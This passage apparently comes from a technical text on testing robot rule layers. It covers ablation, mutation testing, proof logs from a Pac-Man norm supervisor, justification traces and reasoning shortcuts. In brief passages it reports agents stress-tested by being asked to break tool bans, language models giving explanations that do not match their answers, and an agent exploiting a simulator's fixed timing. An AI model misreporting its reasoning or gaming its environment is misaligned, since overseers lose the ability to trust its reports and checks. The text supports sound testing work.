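The competitive version works by a narrow margin because its formula rewards distance from the wrong button rather than arrival at the correct one. A helper that stays still a metre from the wrong button already scores 0.9994, so walking to the correct button adds less than 0.001. The 0.2 threshold doesn't prevent such a narrow margin because it compares the best action with the worst, not with the second best. A tester who reverses or replaces a scoring rule should therefore record the scores as well as the behaviour.

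To reverse a logical rule, the tester has to decide what its opposite is. The opposite of "the robot must not enter" could be "the robot may enter" or "the robot must enter". If no other rule forbids entry, the first has the same effect as deletion. The second forces the robot to enter and shows whether the rule can control its actions, but this test should be run in a simulator. Neither version shows how many violations the original rule prevents, so reversal only complements deletion.

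Reversing a rule can also reveal an effect that a duplicate hides, depending on how the layer resolves conflicts. Suppose the tester reverses one of two identical bans, so that one rule requires entry and the other forbids it. In the logic that Neufeld and colleagues use, neither rule overrides the other unless one has priority. The prover then derives no ban, and the robot may enter. If the layer always gives bans priority, the remaining ban still blocks entry, so reversing the rule, like deleting it, has no visible effect.

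### Mutation testing

Software engineers use a similar method, called mutation testing, to find out how good their tests are. Ennahbaoui and El Hajji (2013), in *Mutation Analysis for Security*, explain it with a program that returns the smaller of two numbers. Changing "less than" to "greater than" creates a faulty copy, or *mutant*. If a test gives a different result on the mutant, the test has *killed* it. Some mutants behave exactly like the original whatever the input. The tester discards these *equivalent* mutants and calculates

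mutation score = mutants killed / all remaining mutants.

Deleting a rule and reversing it are both standard ways to create mutants of a rule set in mutation testing. The tester then uses the mutants to judge the set of situations, whereas in ablation the tester uses the situations to judge a rule. If deleting a rule changes nothing, the rule may therefore be redundant, or the situations may never test it.

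*Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) sets out when a test reveals a faulty rule in XACML, a standard language for access control. The test must make the system evaluate the rule, the faulty version must give a different result from the original, and that difference must change the final decision. For the care robot, a test of the bathroom ban needs a situation in which the rule layer checks the ban, someone is in the bathroom, and no other rule determines the decision. If deleting a rule has no effect, the tester can check which of these conditions failed.

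Xu and colleagues also derive the exact conditions under which changing a rule changes the decision, for each way of combining rules. If permissions always win, deleting a ban changes the decision only when no other rule fires (leaving aside errors in evaluating the rules). Reversing the ban changes the decision whenever no permission fires, even if other bans do. If bans always win, reversing one of two identical bans has no effect, so Martin and Xie's claim that reversing any reachable rule changes some decision is slightly too strong.

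Mutation scores can be high when the tests exercise the rules. *Testing Medical Rules Web Services in Practice* (2024) created 2,279 mutants of medical rules, and the best automatically generated tests killed 96% of the mutants of one type of rule and all the mutants of another. Other generated tests rarely met the conditions for applying a rule and could not kill the mutants.

A missing ban is especially easy to overlook, because an agent can perform all its normal tasks without it. In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) altered the permissions of language-model agents that hand tasks to one another. When they turned a ban on using a tool into a permission, three ordinary styles of test suite caught 49% to 62% of the detectable changes. When they only deleted the ban, the suites caught 19% to 28%. Deleting the ban still left the agent unable to use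 the tool, because the system's default also blocks anything not expressly allowed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh add that agents seldom try a forbidden action even when they can. They propose testing each ban by directly asking the agent to break it.

Mutants can also expose faults in the checking software. *Text2NGAC* (2026) describes a system that extracts access rules from written documents and verifies them. The verifier missed some planted errors until the developers fixed a gap they had not noticed.

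If the agent behaves randomly, a mutant may seem different when nothing relevant has changed. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each test three times and counted a mutant as killed if at least two runs differed from the original's usual behaviour. By this criterion, an unaltered agent that departs from its usual behaviour in 20% of runs would fail a given test about 10% of the time, and at least one of ten independent tests about two times in three. The tester should therefore put an unaltered copy through the same procedure. If the copy counts as killed nearly as often as the mutants, the tests are detecting randomness, not the rule's effect.

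## Reading proof and firing logs

Deleting or reversing a rule shows what the rule contributes over many runs, but not why the layer forbade a particular action at a particular moment. The tester has to read the reasoner's log to find that out.

### What the prover records

The supervisor that Neufeld and colleagues built for Pac-Man uses SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. Before each move, the supervisor gives SPINdle the facts about the current state, strict rules (which have no exceptions), defeasible rules, defeaters (which express exceptions) and priorities (which determine which of two conflicting rules takes precedence).

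SPINdle's log gives every rule one of three statuses. A rule is *applicable* if its conditions hold and its conclusion follows, *discarded* if its conditions don't hold, and *defeated* if a defeater or a stronger rule overrides it. For example, the care robot has a rule against entering an occupied bathroom, with an exception for a call for help. The rule is discarded if the bathroom is empty, applicable if someone is inside, and defeated if that person calls for help.

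SPINdle also tags its conclusions. As *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* explains, +Δ marks a conclusion that follows from facts and strict rules alone, and +∂ marks one that holds by default because nothing defeats it. The tags −Δ and −∂ mark conclusions that the prover could not establish in the corresponding way. If "North is forbidden" has the tag −∂, the prover found no undefeated argument against moving north, but there may be no rule that expressly permits the move.

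### "North is forbidden", line by line

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two cells north, at (2, 5). SPINdle derives its conclusion as follows.

| Line | Statement | Basis | Tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pac-Man is at (2, 3) | Fact | +Δ |
| 2 | The ghost is at (2, 5) | Fact | +Δ |
| 3 | The ghost is scared | Fact | +Δ |
| 4 | The ghost is in range to the north | Strict rule, from lines 1 and 2 | +Δ |
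| 5 | Pac-Man must not eat the ghost | The "vegan" rule, which has no conditions | +∂ |
| 6 | Pac-Man must not move north | Defeasible rule, from lines 3, 4 and 5 | +∂ |

Line 4 holds because moving north would take Pac-Man to (2, 4), and the ghost is one step from that cell. The ghost's next move is unknown, so the supervisor treats any move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost as eating one. "North is forbidden" therefore means only that Pac-Man might eat the ghost there.

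SPINdle accepts lines 5 and 6 only after checking for counter-arguments (applicable rules with the opposite conclusion). The basic norm base contains no such rules because all its norms are bans.

If the ghost isn't scared, line 3 disappears and SPINdle discards the rule behind line 6. Suppose instead that the ghost is scared, but the norm base has an exception that lifts the ban after Pac-Man's first violation, and he has already eaten a ghost. The exception defeats the ban in line 5, so the rule behind line 6 is missing a condition and SPINdle discards it again. Someone who looks only at that rule, which is about moving north, sees "discarded" both times and has to check line 5 to learn that an exception caused the second discard.

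The exact wording of a definition matters too. In the 2022 paper, the definition behind line 4 covers ghosts exactly one cell from Pac-Man's next position, which leaves out a ghost already at that position. The 2021 version by Neufeld and colleagues has "one or fewer", so the 2022 wording is probably a slip in the text. If the code had the same error, SPINdle would discard the rule for the nearest ghosts, and nothing in the log would look wrong.

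### Scoring a forced violation

If every available move is forbidden, the supervisor has to pick the least bad one, and it uses the log to do so. For each move *a*, it adds "Pac-Man must do *a*" as a fact and runs the prover again. Facts take precedence over defeasible rules, so every rule that forbids *a* now comes out as defeated. The score is

score(a) = rules applied − rules defeated.

Discarded rules don't count. The supervisor offers the policy the move with the highest score, or several moves if they tie.

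Suppose six rules apply whichever move Pac-Man makes. Standing still breaks one of them, so it scores 5 − 1 = 4. Going west breaks two, so it scores 4 − 2 = 2. With *n* such rules, a move that breaks *d* of them scores (n − d) − d = n − 2d, so the best move is the one that breaks the fewest rules. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from a principle that Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher, discussed in connection with conflicting commands in the Vedas.

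The ranking can change if a move triggers more rules. The rule that Pac-Man must stand still if he eats a ghost takes effect this way. Given a move east as an assumption, the prover can derive that Pac-Man eats the ghost. This triggers the duty to stand still, which the move breaks.

Extra rules can also distort the score. A move that triggers and fulfils three minor duties gains three points, more than the two it would lose by breaking another ban. Writing the same ban twice doubles its weight. Breaking a ban on injuring a resident loses no more points than breaking a ban on blocking a corridor, so a designer who wants some rules to matter more has to add weights.

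In an ordinary run, "defeated" means that an exception or a stronger rule overrode the rule, but in a scoring run it usually means that the move would break the rule. A script that tallies defeated rules across the log would combine exceptions with violations, so scoring runs need their own label.

An empty list of compliant moves is ambiguous too. It can mean that every move was forbidden, but the supervisor also returns an empty list if SPINdle fails to produce a full set of conclusions, for instance because two norms contradict each other. Neufeld and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the basic Pac-Man rules. If someone adds rules later, the tester should check that every available move was provably forbidden in each supposedly forced violation.

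### The blue ghost

When no move complies, the supervisor saves a violation report, a timestamped file listing the available moves and the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. After studying these reports, Neufeld and colleagues proved that Pac-Man runs out of compliant moves only when he is trapped between two scared ghosts or cornered by one in a dead end.

But Pac-Man can also eat a blue ghost when a compliant move is available, by entering a power pellet's cell at the same moment as a ghost that isn't yet scared. This happens because, after Pac-Man's move, the game marks the ghost as scared before it determines who eats whom.

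The facts in the log were true at the time of the check, the proof was valid, and a rerun would give the same verdict. Pac-Man broke no rule as the norm base defines it, but he did what the ban forbids in plain English. The 2021 paper compares him to an agent that has no way of recognising an act as unethical, and the 2022 paper compares him to one whose circumstances change after it has committed itself. The later comparison slightly understates the fault in the rules, because the effect of a power pellet is entirely predictable. The norm base could have covered this case by defining a move onto a power pellet as eating any ghost within reach.

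The supervisor writes no violation report in such cases. The tester can find them by getting the list of eaten ghosts from the game itself and checking that each ghost has either a matching report or an exception that allowed eating it.

### Other kinds of trace

s(CASP), a system for answer set programming, works backwards from a question to the facts that answer it. Arias, Carro and colleagues (2020), in *Justifications for Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming*, turn the path it takes into a *justification tree*, in which each statement stands above the statements that support it, and then into English. In one example, the program recommends an implanted lens for an eye patient called Peter. The tree also explains why it rejected the alternatives. Peter can't afford laser surgery because he is a student with no evidence of rich parents, glasses are impractical because he likes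 sports, and he is too afraid of touching his eyes to wear contact lenses.

Negative explanations help test a rule layer, because a tester often needs to know why the layer did *not* forbid something. Two similar wordings have different meanings, though. "There is no evidence that the bathroom is occupied" means only that s(CASP) couldn't derive that it is occupied, perhaps because the room has no sensor, whereas "It is not the case that the bathroom is occupied" requires explicit evidence that the room is empty.

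By default, the tree gives only one explanation even when there are several. There were two grounds for ruling out laser surgery, but Peter's tree contains only one. Likewise, if two bans keep the care robot out of a bathroom, the tree may include just one. A tester who counts the bans that appear would then conclude that the other never matters. Arias and colleagues note that s(CASP) could produce every derivation, but this would take longer.

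In a program that recommends treatment for heart failure, producing a single tree slowed s(CASP) by at most 15%. But computing the answer itself took 340 milliseconds, which is fast enough for reviewing an incident but too slow for many robots that have to react in real time.

In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019) record a robot's reasoning as beliefs, desires and intentions. For the care robot, such a trace might contain the belief that bathroom 2 is occupied, the goal of delivering towels and the intention to wait. The researchers also use a model checker, a program that checks every possible execution of a system, to verify that the robot's decision rules follow its code of ethics. They point out that the robot's beliefs may be wrong, so this can prove only that it acts for the right reasons, not that it always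 does the right thing. Investigators still need a log to establish that the robot in the field was running the verified rules.

A *reason theory* ties each obligation to the fact that creates it. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a delivery robot that has to cross a narrow bridge and could push people off it. Under one rule, the robot must wait if someone is on the bridge. Under another, it must mount a rescue if someone is drowning. A rule is *triggered* if its condition holds. It is *binding* if it is triggered, no stronger triggered rule defeats it, and its conclusion doesn't contradict those of the other rules the robot is following. If the robot can't both wait and rescue, and rescue has priority, only the rescue rule is binding. The trace then shows that the robot should mount a rescue because someone is drowning.

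If neither rule has priority, the robot picks one at random. It can also learn from a "moral judge", a person or program that tells it what it should have done and why. The software adds the judge's rule if it is new and ranks it above the rules the robot followed instead, so the norm base can change from one day to the next.

Alcaraz represents the debate over each norm as a graph of arguments that attack one another. Some arguments make the norm irrelevant in the current situation and others reinstate it, so the graph shows exceptions to exceptions as well as the final verdict.

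### Why a correct trace can still mislead

The best-known warning about such traces comes from MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s. It recommended antibiotics for serious infections and could explain its advice by listing the rules it had used. William Clancey tried to use these rules to teach medical students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he reported that the trace showed which rules had run but not why they were sound. For example, one rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. The drug can stain growing teeth, but the program didn't contain this information because it could apply the rule without it. A student who doesn't know the reason can't judge when an exception might be justified, for instance if a child's life is at risk and no other drug will work.

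Some conditions in MYCIN's rules weren't medical reasons. One rule checked that the patient was an adult so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child was an alcoholic. Justification trees can also contain conditions that aren't reasons for the conclusion. Peter's tree lists his short sight as part of the case against laser surgery, although short sight is a reason to consider the operation. s(CASP) includes it only to avoid unnecessary searching.

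The word "justification" can hide this problem because it has two senses. In *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), the justification of an s(CASP) answer is the trace of its derivation. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a definition closer to everyday use, in which a justification explains why a decision is good but need not explain how it was made. A proof log shows how the layer reached its verdict, but not whether the verdict was good.

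Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a simulation of the bridge robot that illustrates how much a trace can leave out. In each of two tests, the robot started 1,000 times in a position where it could reach a drowning person quickly only by risking pushing someone else off the bridge. It arrived in time in 761 runs when the person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, but in only 413 when the chance was 30%. It pushed someone off the bridge about 450 times in each test. Its reasoning in both tests was that someone was drowning and that rescue outranks waiting.

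In a version without these random elements, an agent with no reason theory did better. It had learnt from a combined reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing people. It waited one step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time. In 1,000 runs, it rescued everyone who fell in and pushed nobody. Dargasz objects that this agent had exploited the simulation's fixed drowning time, which a robot in the real world wouldn't know. The objection is fair, but it concerns whether the priority is a good one, which no trace could show.

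### Connecting the log to what the robot did

A log can contain valid reasoning that had no influence on what the robot did. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* makes this criticism of language models, which may explain a different answer from the one they gave or make up a reason. The same can happen with rule layers, for example when a developer precomputes a shield as a table and runs a separate reasoner to produce readable explanations. If someone then updates only the table, the explanations will no longer match the decisions.

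A tester can check whether the process that writes the log also makes the decisions by changing one of its rules in a simulator. Suppose the base policy proposes entering an occupied bathroom, and the rule layer makes the robot wait because a rule bans entry. The tester deletes that rule. If the log now lists entry as permitted but the robot still waits, something other than the logged reasoning is stopping it.

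Replaying the log tests the reasoning itself. The tester gives each entry's facts and rules to a fresh copy of the prover and compares the new verdict with the logged one. With SPINdle, the tester only needs to check whether a ban on the action taken is provable. An average proof took 1.1 milliseconds in Pac-Man, so replaying 10,000 decisions would take about 11 seconds.

How much a replay tests depends on where it starts. The Pac-Man supervisor writes new definitions for each state, so a replay from the logged rules tests only the prover, while one from the logged positions also tests the software that writes the definitions. The replay needs anything the layer has stored, such as whether Pac-Man has already eaten a ghost, and the result of any random choice between conflicting rules. It will also reproduce a verdict that was based on false facts.

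The tester should also match each verdict to the command that reached the motors, using the motor controller's own record and a shared step number. If the robot performed a forbidden action, the log should show that no compliant action was available. Comparing totals isn't enough, because equal totals could come from different runs. In 1,000 runs of the basic simulation, Dargasz counted 44 conflicts between the two duties and 44 people pushed off the bridge, and inferred that the robot pushed people only when the duty to rescue took priority. This is very likely right, since the network that guards against pushing also flagged the correct moves as risky, but matching the events run by run would show whether the pushes and conflicts occurred together.

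Matching requires agreement on what counts as obeying a rule. Dargasz's robot and the program that served as its moral judge reasoned in the same way but applied their conclusions differently. The judge treated the ban on pushing as a ban on stepping onto the bridge while someone is there. The robot's network had learnt only to avoid the push itself, so the robot went onto the bridge anyway. The log entry "do not push" is consistent with both interpretations.

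SPINdle completes its proof before the policy picks a move, so a rule that fired may have changed nothing, even if verdicts and actions always match.

Missing log entries need as much attention as recorded ones. Suppose the motor controller recorded 10,000 decisions, but the rule layer's log has only 9,940 entries, 180 of which are altered decisions. The alteration rate could be anywhere from 1.8% to 2.4%, depending on how many of the 60 missing decisions were altered. Gaps are unlikely to be random. In Pac-Man, scoring a forced violation took between 15 and 114 milliseconds, far longer than an average proof. If a robot stopped waiting for its rule layer after 10 milliseconds, the log would be missing every forced violation but few routine decisions.

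### What to keep for later review

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, to store sensor data and the control processes that acted on it. Bremner and colleagues built such a recorder into their robot's ethical layer. They argue that sensor data and control records aren't enough, because people must also be able to follow how the robot got from the data to its conclusion. They also want outsiders to have access to the records, and note that makers of partly automated cars have so far let only their own experts see this kind of data.

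For a robot with a separate rule layer, each decision needs the following entries.

| Entry | What it allows a reviewer to do |
|---|---|
| Step number and time | Find gaps and match the entry to the motor controller's record |
| Sensor data, or a link to it | Check the extracted facts |
| Extracted and remembered facts | Replay the reasoning |
| Versions of the norm base, fact extractor and policy | Replay it with the right software |
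| Status of every rule, and any scores | See which exceptions applied and how the layer ranked bad options |
| The base policy's own choice, and any random draws | Identify altered decisions and reproduce ties |
| Command sent to the motors | Check that the verdict took effect |

Reasoning logs take up little space. The Pac-Man supervisor rarely had more than 50 rules at a time, so 10,000 decisions would produce at most about half a million rule statuses, or a few megabytes. Video takes up far more space, and footage from a nursing home's bathrooms is also far more sensitive. Storing the two separately makes sense, with stricter access and earlier deletion for the footage.

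The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act doesn't specifically require a record of rules or proofs. A developer might therefore comply with the Act even if nobody could work out from the log why the robot entered the bathroom.

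## What the tests cannot show about learned inputs

As the dressing gown on the hook illustrated, neither an ablation nor a trace can show whether the extracted facts were true.

### What an ablation holds fixed

As before, let *L(s)* be the extracted facts, *π(s)* the base policy's proposal and *E* the rule layer. Let *T(s)* be the true facts. The layer alters a decision when

E(L(s), π(s)) ≠ π(s).

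This condition does not include *T(s)*, so for given extracted facts and a given proposal, whether the layer changes the decision does not depend on whether the facts are true.

A tester who counts violations with a door sensor or a simulator reintroduces *T(s)*, but only in the totals. If the robot still enters three occupied bathrooms with the layer on, the tester can't tell from the count whether the extractor missed the residents or the rules had a gap. The count also omits false alarms, because a robot that waits outside an empty bathroom violates nothing.

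In an invented example, the care robot makes 10,000 decisions, and 400 of them involve a real hazard. Its detector finds 90% of the hazards and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other decisions. A rule fires whenever the detector reports a hazard.

| | Hazard | No hazard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | 360 | 96 | 456 |
| Rule does not fire | 40 | 9,504 | 9,544 |

All 456 firings are logically valid, and replaying the logged facts would reproduce each one. But 96 of them (21%) depend on logged facts that are false. The log contains no firings for the 40 missed hazards.

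The share of false firings depends on how common hazards are as well as on the detector, so a detector that seems reliable on a busy ward can look poor on a quiet one. If only 40 of the 10,000 decisions involved a hazard, the same detector would produce 36 correct firings and about 100 false ones, so 73% of the firings would rest on false facts.

False alarms are much easier to find than misses. A reviewer can watch the footage for all 456 firings and find the 96 false ones. The 40 misses are spread among 9,544 decisions in which nothing seemed to happen. A random sample of 500 of these would contain about two misses on average, and none about 12% of the time. Reviewers can find misses more efficiently by sampling where they are likely, such as at night or in rooms with a partly blocked view, or by installing a second sensor that doesn't share the camera's weaknesses.

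A detector that finds 90% of hazards may also prevent much less than 90% of the harm, because the base policy often uses the same camera. Suppose 300 of the 400 hazards are easy to see. The detector finds them all, but the policy would have avoided them anyway. The other 100 are in poor light, and the detector finds 60 of them. If the policy proposes a dangerous action in 25 of these 100, and the detector finds the same share of those 25, the layer stops 15 and lets ten through. It prevents 60% of the harm, although the detector finds 90% of the hazards.

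### When the label contains the moral judgement

An extractor can make few factual errors and still make the system's moral decisions. For example, the norm base might contain only the rule "do not do what is harmful", while a neural network, possibly a language model asked directly, determines which actions are harmful.

This system passes every test in the preceding sections. Deleting the rule makes the robot do things that the network labels harmful, and reversing it makes the robot seek them out. The log shows the rule firing before each altered decision, and a replay gives the same verdicts. The rule controls the robot's behaviour but contributes almost nothing to the judgement of what is harmful. It blocks whatever the network labels harmful, and the network's weights determine that label. By editing the rule, the designers can change whether the robot avoids the actions labelled harmful,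 but they can't change which actions get that label.

A tester can measure how the learned input affects a robot's decisions by keeping the norm base fixed and replacing the network. Suppose a second network learns "harmful" from the same scenes, but with labels from different people. If the robot now acts differently in 8% of decisions, the network is the cause, since the norm base is unchanged. Retraining the first network on its original labels provides a baseline, because chance in training also changes some decisions.

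Most labels fall somewhere between observation and judgement. People can settle whether a bathroom is occupied by looking inside. To settle whether a resident is in distress, they may need to know the resident. They may disagree about whether an action is harmful even when they agree on everything that happened. Designers can move some of the judgement back into the norm base by defining such terms. For example, the Pac-Man supervisor defines "eating a ghost" by the ghost's state and distance, so anyone can read the definition and object to it.

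Judgements can also get into labels that sound factual. BDD-OIA contains about 22,500 dashcam frames for testing driving software. Annotators labelled each frame with the right driving actions and the facts behind them, such as a red light or a pedestrian. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) shows two of these frames in which pedestrians are crossing the road. In one, the pedestrians are the only reason to stop, and the frame is labelled "pedestrian". In the other, the traffic light is also red, and the frame does not have that label. "Pedestrian" therefore means something like "a pedestrian who is the reason for stopping". A network that learns this label has already made part of the decision that a rule about pedestrians is supposed to make.

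### Reasoning shortcuts

Some developers don't label individual facts. They train the extractor and the rules together and correct the extractor only when the final decision is wrong, so it can learn the wrong facts without anyone noticing. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) was an early paper to describe such cases as *reasoning shortcuts*. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a reasoning shortcut as a case where a system makes accurate predictions that comply with its rules but has learnt the underlying concepts incorrectly.

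The main example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network reports every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops whenever it should. Training doesn't correct the network, because the car never makes a wrong decision. But the trace is misleading, because it attributes a stop for a pedestrian to a red light that isn't there.

The mistake becomes dangerous when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine moving the network to an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then keep driving when people were in the road.

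*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* sets out how to count the shortcuts that a set of rules allows. Let *g* be the true combination of facts, *α(g)* the combination that the extractor reports and *β* the function that turns facts into a decision. The extractor leads to the right decision every time if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data.

The car example has four possible combinations of pedestrian and red light. When neither is present, the car should go, so the extractor must report neither. In the other three cases the car should stop, and it will stop if the extractor reports any of those three combinations. This allows 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reporting the facts that always produce the right decision, but only one of them reports the facts correctly in every case.

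More examples of the same kind don't help, because all 27 possibilities already handle every case correctly. A second rule can help. If training also includes emergencies, in which the vehicle must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, only four of the 27 possibilities remain, and all four report pedestrians correctly. Another solution is to build the extractor so that its report on pedestrians depends only on whether there is a pedestrian, and its report on red lights only on whether the light is red. This leaves only the correct possibility.

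Experiments confirm that shortcuts are common. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) trained systems to add two handwritten digits, using labels for the sums but not for the digits. Even when the training data contained every pair of digits, 83% to 100% of the systems learnt a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the network processed each digit separately.

Separate processing is not enough if the training data are incomplete. In a harder version of the task, training covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, which allows shortcuts. For example, if 0 appears only with 6, and 2 only with 8, a network could read both 0 and 6 as 3, and both 2 and 8 as 5, and still get the right sums.

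Andolfi and Giunchiglia report results on this task for DeepProbLog, a system that uses explicit rules to calculate the sum from the extracted digits. On average it got 87% of the sums right but only 8% of the digits. With an extra training term that encourages the network to use all ten digits, it got 99% of the sums and 1% of the digits. Random guessing would get about 10% of the digits, so the network had learnt to tell them apart but consistently mislabelled them. A second method, Semantic Loss, got 99% of the sums and 8% of the digits, but this is weaker evidence about rule layers because its sums come directly from a neural network.

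Driving data show a similar pattern. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports F1 scores for DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA. The F1 score combines misses and false alarms, and 100 is perfect. The system scored 71 for driving actions and 39 for the facts behind them. Training it on labels for the facts as well raised its score for facts to 61 but lowered its score for actions to 68. A tester who looked only at the actions would have preferred the version that scored worse on the facts.

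Deleting a single rule can expose a shortcut in the network if the tester knows what was in front of the car. Suppose the norm base has separate rules for pedestrians and red lights, and the network labels every pedestrian as a red light. If the tester deletes the red-light rule, the car stops braking for pedestrians, although the pedestrian rule is still in force. The fault is in the network, but the tester could easily conclude that the red-light rule protects pedestrians.

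Another kind of shortcut makes a rule impossible to break. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that a network can satisfy "if P, then Q" by always reporting that P is false. If the care robot's extractor learns mainly from the rule "if the bathroom is occupied, wait", it may learn to report every bathroom as empty. The log would then show no violations, but it would also show that the rule never fired, which in a busy building is a reason to inspect the extractor.

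Developers can look for some shortcuts before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, study extractors that may relabel concepts but never merge two into one. They prove that rules can exclude shortcuts in this setting only if no swap of two concepts leaves every constraint satisfied. "Pedestrian" and "red light" fail this check because the car's rule treats them alike. Rules that pass the check may still allow shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether rules exclude all shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for large rule sets. Their repair algorithm adds constraints until no shortcuts remain.

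Reasoning shortcuts are mainly a risk for extractors that learn from decisions. A network that learns from photographs labelled "occupied" or "empty" has much less freedom to learn such shortcuts, although it may still rely on irrelevant cues, such as a light being on. Direct labels also help only if they mean what their names suggest. A network trained on BDD-OIA's pedestrian labels might detect the light but no pedestrian when people cross at a red light. In the ambulance, that error could be as dangerous as a shortcut.

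### Studies that assume the facts are correct

Most published tests of rule layers avoid these problems because a game or simulator supplies the facts. In the 2022 Pac-Man study by Neufeld and colleagues, for instance, the system does not have to recognise ghosts in images.

In their 2026 work on restraining bolts, Neufeld and colleagues assume a labelling function that gives the true facts for each state, and call this "a strong assumption in many real-world problems". They argue that another technique, such as object detection, could supply the labels, and that the assumption lets them study compliance with norms separately from fact extraction.

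This is a sensible way to divide up the research, but the results describe the best case, in which the facts are all correct. The Pac-Man supervisor kept the hungry agent from eating about 1,700 ghosts per thousand games. If a camera-based extractor had missed one in ten of those ghosts, Pac-Man would have eaten about 213 instead of 43, with the same rules and policy.

### Giving the rules true facts

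In a simulator, a tester can measure the extractor's contribution by bypassing it. The rule layer receives the true facts *T(s)* from the simulator, while the policy continues to use its normal sensors. The tester then compares

E(L(s), π(s)) with E(T(s), π(s)).

Suppose the care robot repeats its 200 delivery rounds under three conditions, with the same starting states and random seeds. The numbers are again invented.

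| Condition | Rounds with a violation | Rounds with a late delivery |
|---|---|---|
| No rule layer | 18 | 10 |
| Rule layer with extracted facts | 3 | 26 |
| Rule layer with true facts | 1 | 19 |

More accurate facts would prevent two of the three remaining violations. The last one must have another cause, such as a gap in the rules or a situation with no compliant action. The extractor also accounts for seven of the 16 extra late deliveries, probably because of false alarms. The other nine result from following the rules. With so few violations, the tester would need many more rounds to be confident about how many are due to the extractor and how many have other causes.

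The tester can also do this without new runs, by computing the verdict for each logged decision once from the extracted facts and once from the true ones. In the detector example, the two verdicts would differ in 96 + 40 = 136 of the 10,000 decisions. Replacing one fact at a time shows which facts cause the differences. This method measures single decisions, so it doesn't show where the robot would have gone next.

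Tests need to compare the extracted facts with the true facts, as well as the verdicts each leads to. If the car's network labels pedestrians as red lights, both sets of facts lead to the same verdict every time, so a test that compared only verdicts would miss the shortcut.

Simulated images are often cleaner than real ones, so the extractor may do better in the simulator than in a real nursing home. There, door sensors can provide the true values of some facts, and a nurse can check a sample of others. Fact substitution doesn't work for a label such as "harmful" because the simulator has no true value for it.

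### Changing the scene and checking the labels

A tester can find out what a label depends on by changing only one feature of a scene. If the robot labels a bathroom "occupied", the tester can remove the dressing gown from the hook and run the extractor again. If the label changes to "empty", the dressing gown was probably the reason. For the car, the tester can add a pedestrian to an empty street and check whether "pedestrian" changes and "red light" doesn't.

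The same method can reveal which features a "harmful" label depends on. For example, the network might label it harmful to leave a resident alone, but drop the label when the tester changes only the resident's apparent age or skin colour. The rule mentions neither feature, so reading the norm base could not have revealed this. Edited images can contain artefacts that affect the network, so the tester should also make a few edits that should not matter, such as changing the colour of the towels. The method tests only the features that the tester thinks to change.

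To find errors that nobody anticipated, people need to label a sample of ordinary scenes without seeing the network's answers. At least two people should label each scene, because the network can't be expected to agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other. Suppose two nurses each mark 20% of scenes as showing distress, and they agree on 80% of scenes. If their judgements were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%. A standard measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

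κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.375, the two nurses agree too little about "distress" for their labels to settle whether the network is right. An audit can still show whether the network's labels match one nurse's more often than the other's.

Existing labels also need checking, because a low score against them may reflect errors in the labels as well as in the network. Andolfi and Giunchiglia found BDD-OIA frames labelled with both "move forward" and "stop", and a frame labelled with a rider who is already far away.

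Correcting the extractor can take very little labelling in a simple task, such as recognising clean images of single digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave DeepProbLog one labelled image per digit and trained it to compare new images with these examples, and the share of correct digits rose from 8% to 97%. The method worked much less well on the busy street scenes of BDD-OIA. With 126 labelled frames, the F1 score for facts rose only from 8 to 16, and the score for actions fell from 61 to 41. The starting score of 8 for facts is far below the 39 in the earlier study of the same system, so the two studies probably differ in how they set up or scored the task.

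Renaming the facts may also correct them. If the network consistently reports pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, swapping the two names fixes the error. But if it reports both as red lights, renaming can't separate them.

Marconato and colleagues report that these systems tend to be very confident even about wrongly learnt concepts, so the network's confidence is a poor guide to which concepts to check. Their method, bears, trains five to ten extractors and encourages them to satisfy the rules in different ways. If one extractor confuses pedestrians with red lights and another doesn't, their disagreement shows that the rules and training data don't determine the concept. People can then label those cases first.

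### Shields that allow for uncertainty

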